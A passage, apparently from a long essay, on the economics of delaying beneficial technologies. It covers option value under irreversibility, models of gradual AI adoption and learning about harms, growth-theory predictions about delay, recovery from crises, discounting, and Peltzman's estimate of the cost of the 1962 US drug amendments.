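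Patients who survive the wait with permanent injuries are a harder case. A person paralysed before the treatment arrived can receive money and care, but perhaps never enough to make up for the injury. Sunstein (*Irreparability as Irreversibility*, 2018) counts such losses as irreparable too, and adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough.

A wrongdoer seems to owe less when the victim cannot be fully compensated. Todd Karhu's *Non-Compensable Harms* gives the example of Jones, who owes Smith compensation if he wrongfully breaks Smith's finger. If Jones kills Smith instead, nobody is left to compensate, so, leaving aside what he owes Smith's family, the worse act would create the lighter duty. Karhu avoids this result by arguing that wrongdoers have a duty to compensate their victims as far as they can and a separate duty to restore to the world the value they wrongfully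 removed. On this view, a wrongdoer whose victim cannot be compensated must still do good elsewhere in proportion to the harm, but doing good elsewhere does not replace compensation that a victim can still receive.

If a regulator wrongfully held back the treatment, perhaps for fear of blame, then by Karhu's argument the state would seem to owe the world about 300,000 lives' worth of good. It might provide this by paying for cheap medicines in poor countries, which could restore the total but would not compensate any of the patients who died. Karhu's argument covers only wrongful harm, so a delay that the trials justified would create no such duty.

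After a delay, people can still do good elsewhere, though they can do nothing for the dead. After extinction, nobody remains to be compensated or to do good elsewhere.

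## The value of waiting when both choices have irreversible costs

A regulator who can postpone a decision may learn enough to avoid a loss altogether, rather than compensate for it afterward, which is why keeping a choice open has option value. Economists first developed this idea for wilderness and forests, where building was the irreversible step. Delaying a beneficial technology is harder to judge because people also suffer irreversible losses while they wait.

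### Building now or later

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) considered a natural area that a government could develop now or later. The government can't turn developed land back into wilderness, and it doesn't yet know how much people will come to value that wilderness. Suppose the best current guess is that development is worth slightly more than preservation. An analyst who compares only those two estimates will tell the government to build now. But if the government waits, it may learn how much people value the wilderness and can then decide whether to build. Arrow and Fisher therefore treated the loss of that choice as an extra cost of developing now.

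In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages take irreversible steps too often, and called this the "irreversibility effect". The result holds even for a *risk-neutral* planner, who is indifferent between a certain sum and a gamble with the same average.

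The extra cost Arrow and Fisher identified is now called *quasi-option value*, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails if people are very unwilling to shift consumption between dates, as a delay requires.

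### A two-period example

The numbers in this example are invented. A technology yields 10 in the first period if society adopts it now. If it is safe, it yields another 100 later, whether society adopts it now or waits one period. There is a 5 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it now brings an irreversible loss of 1,000 and no later benefit. Waiting one period reveals whether it is safe.

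Adopting now is worth 10 + 95 − 50 = 55, where 95 is 95 percent of the later benefit and 50 is 5 percent of the loss. Waiting is worth 95, because society gives up the 10 but never adopts a dangerous technology. An analyst who compared adopting now only with never adopting would approve the technology, since 55 is more than zero, even though waiting is worth more.

Waiting avoids an expected loss of 50 but causes a loss of 10, for a net gain of 40. Traeger (2014) explains that economists use two measures of option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning if society waits, here 50. The measure that Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use for investment decisions is the net value of waiting, here 40. A defender of delay should quote the 40, because the 50 leaves out the loss from waiting.

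If the first-period benefit of 10 consists of lives saved, losing it is as irreversible as the loss of 1,000. If society waits, the people who would have been saved die whatever it learns, so their deaths count once, at full value. Waiting still has value because it lets society find out whether the larger loss is real and avoid it if it is.

Small changes to the example reverse the answer:

| Change to the example | Adopt now | Wait | Better choice |
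|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 95 | Wait |
| First-period benefit is 60 instead of 10 | 105 | 95 | Adopt |
| Society can stop the damage after a loss of 100 | 100 | 95 | Adopt |
| Waiting reveals nothing | 55 | 45 | Adopt |
| Restarting after the wait costs 50 | 55 | 47.5 | Adopt |

Waiting avoids an expected loss of 50, so the break-even first-period benefit is 50. If waiting might not expose a dangerous technology, the chance that it does must be above 20 percent for waiting to be worthwhile. A regulator who wants more time should therefore be able to say what they are likely to learn from it.

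The size of the later benefit doesn't affect the choice between adopting now and waiting, because society collects that benefit either way. If it were 10,000 instead of 100, waiting would still be better by 40. So a technology's vast long-run promise is not by itself an argument against a short delay, unless the delay would shrink the later benefits or the wait might never end.

### Restrictions have sunk costs too

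In the original example, society can wait and then adopt the technology at no extra cost, but in practice restrictions can also be hard to undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out that environmental rules impose *sunk costs*, which nobody can recover if the rule later proves unnecessary. For instance, coal-burning utilities install scrubbers and firms scrap working machines. These costs are a reason to delay the rule. But a rule that prevents irreversible damage also has a *sunk benefit*, which is a reason to act early. A standard cost-benefit analysis ignores both reasons, so it is too favourable to the rule where sunk costs are concerned and too unfavourable where sunk benefits are.

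Pindyck cites a model by Charles Kolstad in which pollution is permanent. If a rule limiting pollution has no sunk costs, the prospect of learning faster is a reason to pollute less today, as Arrow and Fisher's argument suggests. If the rule does have sunk costs, uncertainty can raise or lower the best level of pollution.

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, considers a policy that costs $2 billion, all of it sunk, and ends emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment currently does $20 of damage a year. In ten years, society will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30, which are equally likely. Under the standard analysis, the policy has a net benefit of $0.5 billion. Yet waiting ten years is better than acting now by $0.087 billion, because there is an even chance that society would regret the expense. If the pollutant decays at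 1 percent a year instead of 2, the damage lasts longer and acting now is better by $0.162 billion.

Widening the range of possible damage to between $0 and $40, with the original decay rate, raises the advantage of waiting to $0.506 billion. The argument for continuing to pollute gets stronger even though the worst case is worse. The average damage stays the same, and society would adopt the policy after bad news anyway, so only the good outcome, in which society is glad it saved the $2 billion, affects the value of waiting. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

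The technology example is the reverse, because adopting is the step that society might regret, and the value of waiting depends on how bad the danger might be. The two cases differ in which step is hard to reverse, and a dispute over a technology may involve both. A regulator who keeps an untested drug off the market for a year incurs little sunk cost. A ban that closes factories and scatters research teams may incur a great deal, and in the example a restarting cost above about 42 is enough to make the delay a mistake. This favours pauses that leave people and equipment in place, though the low cost of restarting may also make such pauses easy to abandon.

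Justus Wesseler (2009) extends the argument to the benefits of technology. In *The Santaniello theorem of irreversible benefits*, he argues that irreversible benefits can justify introducing genetically modified crops immediately, even where an analysis that treats all costs and benefits as reversible would reject them. He also argues that an irreversible benefit weighs more than a reversible one of the same size. Suppose uncertainty leads a careful regulator to demand two euros of reversible benefit for every euro of irreversible cost. One euro of irreversible benefit cancels one euro of irreversible cost, so it is worth two euros of reversible benefit.

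Wesseler's theorem comes closest to putting the critics' slogan into economic terms. If a crop lets farmers use less of a poisonous spray, the illnesses it prevents this year stay prevented even if the government withdraws the crop next year. Higher profits that end when farmers stop planting the crop are a reversible benefit. Lives saved by a treatment are clearly irreversible benefits, like the prevented illnesses. But the theorem cannot show that such benefits outweigh the irreversible costs in a particular case. Hanson, in *Comment on Demont, Wesseler and Tollens*, complains that a related paper on these crops doesn't make clear whether it is about irreversibility or the irreversibility effect. The irreversibility effect is a conclusion about timing, and it depends on probabilities and on what people can learn as well as on whether an outcome, such as a death, is irreversible.

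### A model of gradual adoption

Society rarely adopts a technology all at once. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it seem less likely.

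If the new technology does prove harmful, every sector using it suffers damage and wants to switch back, but some cannot. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman suggest that schools, for example, might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harm learning.

For a technology that suits every sector equally well, a planner should switch a sector to it when

N − O > μ × λ × η × [ O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − h) ]

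where:

- O and N are the sector's yearly output with the old and the new technology, which grow at the rates g and h.
- μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming.
- η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.
- δ is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of N.
- ρ is the discount rate.

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, μ × λ × η is the yearly risk that a disaster strikes and the sector can't switch back. The bracket is the loss in that case, which is all the future output of the old technology plus all the future damage beyond what the new technology produces. The model's only reason for going slowly is η, the chance of being unable to switch back. If η were zero, the right side would be zero, and a sector should switch as soon as the new technology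 produced more than the old one.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the condition with a 20 percent initial chance of disaster, an expected wait of 20 years if a disaster is coming, and a 50 percent chance that a sector is trapped. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8 percent.

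Surprisingly, a better technology should thus spread more slowly. One reason is the assumption that damage grows with the technology's capabilities. At a 4 percent discount rate, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows at 2.6 percent a year and 500 if it grows at 3.8 percent. The other reason is that when output grows almost as fast as people discount it, most of the technology's value lies far in the future, so a short delay loses only a small part of it.

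However, Acemoglu and Lensman prove only that faster growth means less adoption after some date, so the faster technology can be ahead before then. As an illustration, applying the condition to their figures puts the faster technology slightly ahead after 20 years, with adoption in about 5 percent of sectors against 3 percent for the slower one. After 40 years it is far behind, at about 30 percent against 78 percent. By then the chance that a disaster will ever happen has fallen to about 3 percent, but that is still too high for adoption in the sectors where the damage would be greatest.

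Private firms will usually adopt a new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it first in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A tax designed for each sector would correct this, but would require detailed knowledge of the damage in each. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a cruder rule can still improve on leaving firms alone. It lets the less dangerous sectors choose freely and keeps the technology out of the others until a set date. This rule gives up less than a general pause, because it delays the technology only where a mistake would do serious harm.

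### How far the result depends on its assumptions

The link between capability and damage matters most. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman find that if the damage is a fixed amount, faster growth raises the optimal rate of adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. The result also reverses in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output. The abstract of the journal version (2024) limits the claim to damages that are "large and proportional to the new technology's productivity". They argue that many of the feared dangers of AI do grow with its capabilities. That seems right for cyberattacks, but less obvious for job losses, which might level off once machines had taken over a task.

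The discount rate matters nearly as much. Acemoglu and Lensman must assume that it exceeds the new technology's growth rate, since otherwise the present value of the technology's output would be infinite. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero. Their faster case is close to that limit, with a growth rate of 3.8 percent and a discount rate of 4 percent. If the discount rate is 5 percent and everything else is unchanged, the condition gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and about 36 for the slower one, the reverse of their order at 4 percent.

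The planner in the model is also risk neutral, so an extra unit of output is worth the same to rich and poor societies. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that risk aversion could greatly change the trade-off, as it does in Charles Jones's model of growth and extinction risk.

They also measure everything in output. In their numerical example, the two technologies start out equally productive, so society gives up almost nothing by waiting for the first few years. That is a poor description of a working cure. If the new technology instead produces 50 percent more than the old one from the first day, and the possible damage is unchanged, then with growth of 2.6 percent, about 30 percent of sectors should adopt it immediately. If delay kills people, those deaths belong on the left side of the condition, and in medicine they might be numerous enough to justify switching at once.

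The model also fits extinction badly. Acemoglu and Lensman get their 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. But the disaster they model costs a sector at most five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology can still switch back. Their example produces decades of delay because it assumes a fairly high chance of serious but survivable harm.

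### When only use reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns at the same rate whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. They say that they assume this mostly for simplicity, and that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology has spread everywhere. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, where society discovers harms only through use and so learns nothing by waiting if nobody uses the technology.

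In Joshua Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of society that adopts it in the first period. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but has a 15 percent chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 100 in each period. Using it for one period has an expected value of 10 − 15 = −5. But full adoption reveals whether it is harmful, and there is an 85 percent chance that it is harmless and society gains another 10 in the second period. Discounted by a tenth, that later benefit adds 7.65, so adopting has a total expected value of 2.65. With these numbers, society should try the technology if the chance of harm is below about 17 percent, compared with 10 percent if society could learn nothing from using it. The formula printed in Gans's manuscript would give 21 percent instead of 17, because it has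 a minus sign where his derivation requires a plus.

This example requires that society can withdraw the technology after the first period. When adoption is irreversible, Gans finds that the chance to learn makes optimists more cautious, because they might be stuck with a harmful technology. Pessimists, who would otherwise never adopt the technology, may have reason to try a little of it. Learning in the lab gives neither group a reason to adopt the technology sooner.

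Which kind of learning is realistic depends on the danger. Gans accepts that testing before release works for drugs and building codes, where a product behaves much the same in a test as it does afterwards. He doubts that it works when the effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short test but change behaviour more broadly once millions use it. A regulator who held it back until it was proven safe might be waiting for evidence that only its release could produce.

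Small trials may reveal a danger while limiting the harm. In the two-period example, suppose that only use reveals the danger, but a trial with 5 percent of the population is certain to expose it. The trial yields a benefit of 0.5 in the first period and risks a loss of 50 instead of 1,000. It is worth 0.5 + 95 − 2.5 = 93, almost as much as the 95 from waiting when waiting alone reveals whether the technology is dangerous. Acemoglu and Lensman mention such experiments as a subject for future work, but note that early adoption may increase risk as well as knowledge.

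Gans also recommends investing in ways to limit harm, such as better cybersecurity or regulators who can react faster. In the two-period example, being able to stop the damage after a loss of 100 adds 45 to the value of adopting now, slightly more than the 40 gained by waiting. But he finds that such investments can weaken the argument for adopting quickly in order to learn, since society gains less from discovering a harm it can already contain.

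Trials and mitigation depend on keeping the damage limited. Gans is mainly concerned with job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government may be able to reverse or reduce once it sees them. If the 5 percent trial could set off the full loss of 1,000, it would be worth only 45.5, less than adopting the technology everywhere at once. People would still learn of the danger by using the technology, but too late to act on it. For an AI system that could escape human control, waiting has option value only to the extent that researchers can learn about the danger without running the system where it could escape.

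## Whether a delay shifts the growth path or lowers it for good

In the two-period example, society gets the same later benefit whether it adopts a technology now or waits. If a delay also reduces later benefits, it does more harm than the example shows. A critic of delay can argue that a small yearly loss becomes large when it compounds for a century. A defender can answer that society still gets everything in the end, only later. Both claims are about the gap between the path society follows after a delay and the path it would otherwise have followed.

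In economics, a *level effect* raises or lowers income or welfare at each date without changing its long-run growth rate. A *growth effect* changes that rate, so the gap between the old and new paths keeps widening.

### Four shapes

A delay can produce any of these patterns:

- *Catch-up:* growth runs faster than usual after the delay until the gap closes.
- *Shift:* the whole path moves later by a fixed number of years and then rises at its old rate.
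- *Slower growth:* the growth rate stays lower, so the gap widens every year.
- *Late arrival:* one technology comes late, and its yearly benefit then reaches the same ceiling it would have reached anyway.

The shift causes most of the confusion. Suppose income grows steadily at a rate g, so that income at time t is y(t) = y(0) × e^(gt). If everything happens d years late, income at time t is

y(t − d) = e^(−gd) × y(t)

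If income grows 2 percent a year, a five-year delay leaves it 9.5 percent below the old path at every later date, since e^(−0.1) is about 0.905. Income per head that would have passed $100,000 in 2050 passes it in 2055 instead. Society still reaches every income level it would have reached, so the loss is recoverable. But a person whose whole career falls after the delay earns 9.5 percent less throughout it and never gets the difference back. Both descriptions fit the same curve, and each side in the dispute tends to quote only one of them. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord notes the reverse case, that on an exponential path bringing progress forward improves every later moment by the same proportion.

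If growth slows permanently, the delay grows over time. With growth of 1.8 percent instead of 2 percent, income is 2 percent below the old path after ten years, 9.5 percent below after fifty and 63 percent below after five hundred. Society reaches the income it would have had in year 100 in year 111, and the income it would have had in year 500 in year 556.

Once the treatment arrives three years late, it saves as many people a year as it would have without the delay, so the death toll from the delay stays at 300,000.

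In practice, treatments spread gradually, but this doesn't change the total number of deaths from a delay. Suppose doctors take ten years to adopt the treatment fully. A three-year delay moves the whole adoption curve three years later, so the area between the original and delayed curves is still three years times the ceiling of 100,000 lives a year, or 300,000 lives. This holds for any shape of curve, as long as both curves reach the ceiling. Slow adoption spreads the deaths over more years. If the longer trials persuade doctors to adopt the treatment faster once it is approved, the toll is smaller.

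The population doesn't quite return to its old path, because the 300,000 and any children they would have had are missing from it. The 300,000 would make up less than 0.004 percent of eight billion people, so the effect would be too small to detect in income figures.

A single medicine is an easy case because little else depends on it, but thousands of later inventions depended on electricity. Delaying a technology like that may also delay everything built on it, which looks more like a shift of the whole growth path.

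### What growth theory predicts

Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, gives the best-known model with growth effects. It starts from the fact that ideas are *nonrival*, meaning that one firm's use of a design doesn't prevent another firm from using it. Researchers add to the stock of ideas, A, according to

yearly increase in A = δ × H × A

where H is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is its productivity. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δ × H. A country that puts more skilled people into research therefore grows faster permanently, and Paul Romer concludes that a subsidy for research employment raises the long-run growth rate. By the same reasoning, a permanent rule that drives people out of research lowers it.

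Even in this model, not every restriction slows growth. Romer finds that a subsidy for machinery does not change the growth rate, because it raises the value of skilled workers equally in factories and laboratories. By the same logic, a rule that made machines more expensive would reduce income without slowing growth. He warns that the two effects cancel exactly only because of the equations he chose. Rivera-Batiz and Romer (1991), in *International Trade with Endogenous Technological Change*, use a model of innovation to argue that trade restrictions between similar regions, such as Europe and North America, reduce growth worldwide.

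The growth effect depends on the last term of the equation, which requires researchers' productivity to rise in exact proportion to the stock of ideas, however large that stock becomes. Romer admits that unbounded growth is therefore "more like an assumption than a result of the model". He made the assumption partly for convenience and partly because he saw no sign in recent history that research opportunities were running out.

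Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, relaxed it because the evidence from industrialised countries didn't fit. In the simple version he gives in a later review, Jones (1998), in *Growth*, the equation becomes

yearly increase in A = δ × L × A^φ, with φ less than 1

where L is the number of researchers. Income per head then grows in the long run at σ × n/(1 − φ), where n is population growth and σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. The share of people who do research has dropped out of the formula. If a government permanently cuts research, growth slows for a time and then returns to its old rate, leaving income on a lower path.

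Both results concern permanent changes in research, but the models can also be applied to a temporary change, which is what a delay usually is. In the illustration below, both economies start with 2 percent growth, and in Jones's model, population and the number of researchers each grow by 1 percent a year. The figures ignore whatever the idled researchers produce in other jobs during the delay.

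| Restriction | Model | Income gap after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research stops for five years | Romer | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| All research stops for five years | Jones | 9.1% | 6.1% | 3.7% | under 0.1% |
| Research is 10 percent lower for ever | Romer | 2.0% | 9.5% | 18% | 63% |
| Research is 10 percent lower for ever | Jones | 1.9% | 7.7% | 12% | 19% |

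The model famous for growth effects predicts that a temporary halt would only shift the growth path. Jones's model predicts that the economy would gradually catch up with its old path, because the five missing years of research become an ever smaller share of all research done. But the gap halves only about every seventy years, so everyone alive during the halt would spend the rest of their lives below the old path.

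A permanent restriction is much worse in Romer's model than in Jones's, but the difference takes a long time to appear, and after ten years the loss is almost the same in both. A level effect can also be large. The loss in Jones's model approaches 19 percent, which is equivalent to staying about ten and a half years behind forever.

The historical evidence counts against Romer's version. His equation implies that growth should have accelerated as the number of researchers rose throughout the twentieth century. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) finds that a constant growth rate fits American income per head since the late nineteenth century reasonably well, even though the country devoted a growing share of its effort to research. But steady growth is also hard to explain if research has only level effects, since more research should still have raised growth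 temporarily.

Other economists, including Alwyn Young and Pietro Peretto, restored growth effects. In their models a larger population produces a greater variety of goods, so the research effort behind each product stays the same. Growth no longer accelerates with population, but it still depends on the share of people in research. Jones shows that this works only if the number of products rises in exact proportion to population and φ equals 1. If the number of products grows faster than population, policy again has only level effects. He concludes that choosing between the models requires estimating these quantities, though it seems unlikely that both conditions hold exactly. The rise in American research effort is also hard to reconcile with these models, because they too predict that a larger share of researchers means faster growth.

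The usual reason to expect quick catch-up is copying, which is not the main focus of any of these models. A country that bans a technology while others develop it can later import the finished version, along with what the others learned from their mistakes. If the gap closes at a rate of 10 percent a year, it falls from 9.5 percent to 3.5 percent after ten years and almost disappears after fifty.

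If a delay is worldwide, no country can copy the technology from another. The economy could still catch up afterward if people kept doing related work during the delay, so that factories and trained staff were ready when the technology arrived. A five-year worldwide halt to one line of research would therefore probably do less harm than a halt to all research, and a national halt would do less still, at least to the country's own income.

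### Goods that never appear

Estimates of a restriction's cost may leave out the goods it prevents altogether. Romer (1994) argues in *New goods, old theory, and the welfare costs of trade restrictions* that economists underestimate the cost of tariffs because they assume that the list of available goods never changes.

On that assumption, a tariff mainly discourages buyers who were barely willing to pay the old price, and they lose little by going without. The total loss is on the order of the square of the tariff rate, so a 10 percent tariff costs around 1 percent of national income. If a tariff can also stop firms from introducing goods, Romer calculates that the loss may be as much as twice the tariff rate, or 20 percent of national income for the same tariff.

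The difference comes from the fixed cost of introducing a good. In an invented example, a drug is worth 100 more to patients than it costs to make, but the firm can collect only 40 of that through the price. The firm must first spend 35 on trials and registration, so it expects to gain 5 and plans to go ahead. Then a new rule adds 10 to the fixed cost, and the firm cancels the drug because it would now lose 5. A rule that would have cost the firm 10 has cost society 65, the value of the drug minus the original fixed cost. The loss does not appear in any statistics because the drug has no price and no sales.

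Some evidence suggests that official figures overlook new goods. Broda and Weinstein calculate in *Variety Growth Welfare* that conventional measures may greatly overstate import price inflation because they miss the gains from increased variety.

A regulator should not apply Romer's figure of twice the tariff rate to a safety rule, because it is an upper figure from a trade model that contains no dangerous goods. Romer also does not claim that free markets introduce the right goods, since he finds no simple decentralised way to decide which new goods are worth their fixed costs. But his argument shows why the critics' strongest economic case concerns products that firms abandon. If the drug in the example generates its value evenly over twenty years, a three-year delay loses about 15 percent of that value, while cancellation loses all of it.

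### Whether lost output comes back

In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) tested the traditional view that output falls below its trend in a recession and then rebounds. Using data from a large set of rich and poor countries, they found that the losses from financial crises and some political crises were highly persistent. Output partly rebounded after civil wars, but they found no significant rebound after financial crises.

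*The Economic Scars of Crises and Recessions* (Cerra and Saxena, 2018) reports the output losses that their earlier work found across 190 countries. Output stayed 5 percent lower after a balance-of-payments crisis, 10 percent lower after a banking crisis and 15 percent lower when the two came together. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, these losses equal delays of roughly two and a half, five and eight years. Growth usually returned to its old rate without the burst that would have closed the gap, so the typical pattern was a shift in the growth path.

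The 2008 article dealt with financial and political crises. Cerra and Saxena (2017) extended the work to other recessions and found that all types lead on average to permanent losses of output. They also report that countries do not typically have growth booms before crises and recessions, which weakens the objection that output was artificially high beforehand and so should not be expected to return there.

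Recoveries varied by country. Japan and Thailand fell further and further behind their old trends after the banking crises of the 1990s. Sweden and South Korea returned to their old growth rates but did not regain the lost output. Turkey eventually returned to its old trend after its crisis in 2000, and Mexico rose above its old trend after 1994.

Recovery is also hard to measure, because economists often estimate potential output by smoothing actual output, so a lasting slump lowers the estimate. Cerra and Saxena point out that the gap between actual and potential output in the United States closed after the financial crisis largely because economists revised potential output downwards. Researchers studying a delayed technology could similarly mistake a lasting loss for a recovery if they estimated the trend from the years after the delay.

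The bombing of Japan in the Second World War suggests a more optimistic conclusion. American bombers struck 66 cities and destroyed about 2.2 million buildings. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, Donald Davis and David Weinstein found that most Japanese cities regained their rank by size within about fifteen years. If city growth were purely random, a shock of that kind would have changed the ranking permanently. They attribute much of the recovery to lasting advantages of location, such as a river, a coast or a plain, which the bombing did not destroy.

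Their measure is relative population, so it is weak evidence about national income. If the war had made every city equally poor, the ranking would not have changed. Recovery also seems to depend on what happens after the shock. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* describes research in which the populations of West German cities recovered much as those in Japan had, while East German cities followed a different course. Decades after people moved back, Tokyo's most heavily damaged neighbourhoods still have lower levels of education and weaker neighbourhood associations.

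In *The economic dynamics of city structure*, Takeda and Yamagishi (2024) found that Hiroshima's internal layout recovered within five years of the atomic bomb. They explain this by the benefits of being near other people and firms, which made it worthwhile to return to the old centre if others were returning too. In their model, the centre could also have failed to recover.

These events differ from a delay in technology. After a bombing, people still know how to build and still have reasons to live by the river, but a delay withholds the knowledge itself. The rapid rebuilding of a city therefore gives little reason to expect rapid catch-up when nobody has yet developed the technology. It is more relevant when a government holds back a finished design, because people can use the design as soon as the rule changes.

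Recessions also differ from delays in that they close firms and put people out of work, and may leave those people less skilled or more cautious afterward. A regulator who keeps one product off the market for three years does none of this to the rest of the economy. The persistent losses that Cerra and Saxena found are therefore little evidence about the effects of a late medicine. They are more relevant to a ban that bankrupts an industry and scatters its workers.

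Still, their results weaken the assumption that economies recover on their own. Anyone who claims that society will catch up after a broad, long delay should be able to explain what will make growth unusually fast afterwards. Without such a mechanism, a shift is the more reasonable guess. For a single product that has substitutes or that nothing else depends on, the better guess is that it only arrives late, in which case the loss ends soon after the delay does.

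### What a permanent loss is worth today

A loss that lasts for ever need not be infinitely bad in an economist's calculation, because economists usually discount later sums. A *discount rate* is the yearly rate at which later welfare, or in many studies later money, counts for less than the same amount now. If income is Y today, grows at g and is discounted at r, a permanent loss of a share s of income has a present value of

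s × Y/(r − g)

With growth of 2 percent and a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent 9.5 percent loss is worth about 3.2 years of present income. With a discount rate of 3 percent, it is worth 9.5 years. If the discount rate falls to the growth rate, the loss's present value becomes infinite, so Romer, like Acemoglu and Lensman, has to restrict how fast value can grow relative to the discount rate.

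The discount rate can also change which kind of delay looks worst. The table shows the present value of three losses, measured in years of present income. All three are illustrations that assume 2 percent growth on the original path.

| Discount rate | 9.5 percent gap that closes at 10 percent a year | Permanent 9.5 percent gap | Growth of 1.8 percent instead of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.9 | 9.5 | 16.7 |
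| 4% | 0.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 7% | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 |

At a discount rate of 3 percent, permanently slower growth is much worse than the shift caused by a five-year delay. At 5 percent the shift is worse, even though the gap from slower growth eventually becomes many times larger. The two are equally bad at about 3.9 percent. If the economy quickly catches up after the delay, the loss is less than a year's income at every rate in the table, so the choice of rate hardly matters.

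Choosing a discount rate requires a reason for discounting, and the reasons differ for money and welfare. Toby Ord accepts discounting money because people can invest what they receive early, and because later generations will probably be richer, so an extra dollar will do less for them. He rejects *pure time preference*, which gives welfare less weight merely because it comes later. He cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to when a benefit reached others, and argues that people matter equally whenever they live. He treats the risk that nobody will be around to enjoy a benefit separately, and prefers to model it directly.

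A permanent loss of income can matter even if later generations are much richer. After a century of 2 percent growth, people would be about 7.4 times as rich as today, or 6.7 times after a five-year delay. The loss stays at 9.5 percent of income, so it grows in dollars as people get richer. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, a common assumption that Ord also uses as an example, losing 9.5 percent of income reduces a rich person's wellbeing by as much as a poor person's. The shift then does the same harm to each person in every generation, so without pure time preference, the total harm depends on how many people live after the delay.

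Having richer neighbours will not make a cure less valuable to a patient dying in fifty years. The only grounds for discounting her death are pure time preference and the chance that she will never exist. At a pure time preference of 3 percent a year, one death today counts as much as 4.4 deaths in fifty years.

This is a problem for critics of delay who rely on both kinds of loss. A high rate of pure time preference gives the 300,000 deaths during the delay more weight relative to anything later, but it also makes a permanent reduction in welfare look small. A low rate makes compound growth a powerful argument against delay, but it also gives great weight to the later generations who would never live if the technology ended humanity.

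## What past delays cost and how much was regained

Economists have estimated the losses from delays to medicines, telephones and a genetically modified rice, and most of their estimates are large. The estimates depend on when the product would have arrived without the rule that delayed it, how many people would have used it, and whether the delay prevented any harm.

### Medicines after 1962

In 1961 and 1962, reports reached the United States that European mothers who had taken thalidomide were giving birth to deformed babies. The FDA had kept the drug off the American market under the existing law, but the alarm helped Congress pass a stricter one. The 1962 drug amendments required firms to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA no longer had to decide within 180 days.

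Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, asked whether patients gained from the 1962 drug amendments. He counted drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Firms introduced 41.5 of these a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how many they would have introduced without the amendments, he fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole shortfall of 25 to the law.

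Peltzman then estimated the value of the missing drugs using *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a product and what they did pay. By his estimate, the new drugs introduced in a single year gave consumers about $52 million of surplus annually before the amendments and about $10 million afterwards. He treated the $42 million difference as a permanent annual loss, which has a present value of $420 million at a discount rate of 10 percent. Each further year of missing drugs added another loss of that size.

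The amendments were meant to stop people wasting money on drugs that did not work. If there had been much waste, buyers should have abandoned many of the older drugs as they learned from experience. But the drugs introduced just before the amendments still had the same share of their markets four years after launch. Peltzman estimated the waste at $0.4 million in the first year and the net loss from the amendments at $330 million to $400 million a year, about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions. He warned readers not to take the figures too literally.

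Doctors and patients may not notice that a drug is useless, so Peltzman also looked at expert opinion. The American Medical Association had reviewed 80 of the new drugs from 1960–62 and 94 of those from 1964–70. By his deliberately harsh reading of its reviews, 16 of the earlier drugs and 9 of the later ones were ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. The doubtful share fell from 20 percent to just under 10. Peltzman argued that this apparent improvement could be due to chance, and that waste had fallen only roughly in proportion to the value of new drugs as a whole. Even if patients would otherwise have kept wasting money on the doubtful drugs forever, the amendments would have saved them $139 million a year, far less than the loss. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have done about as well.

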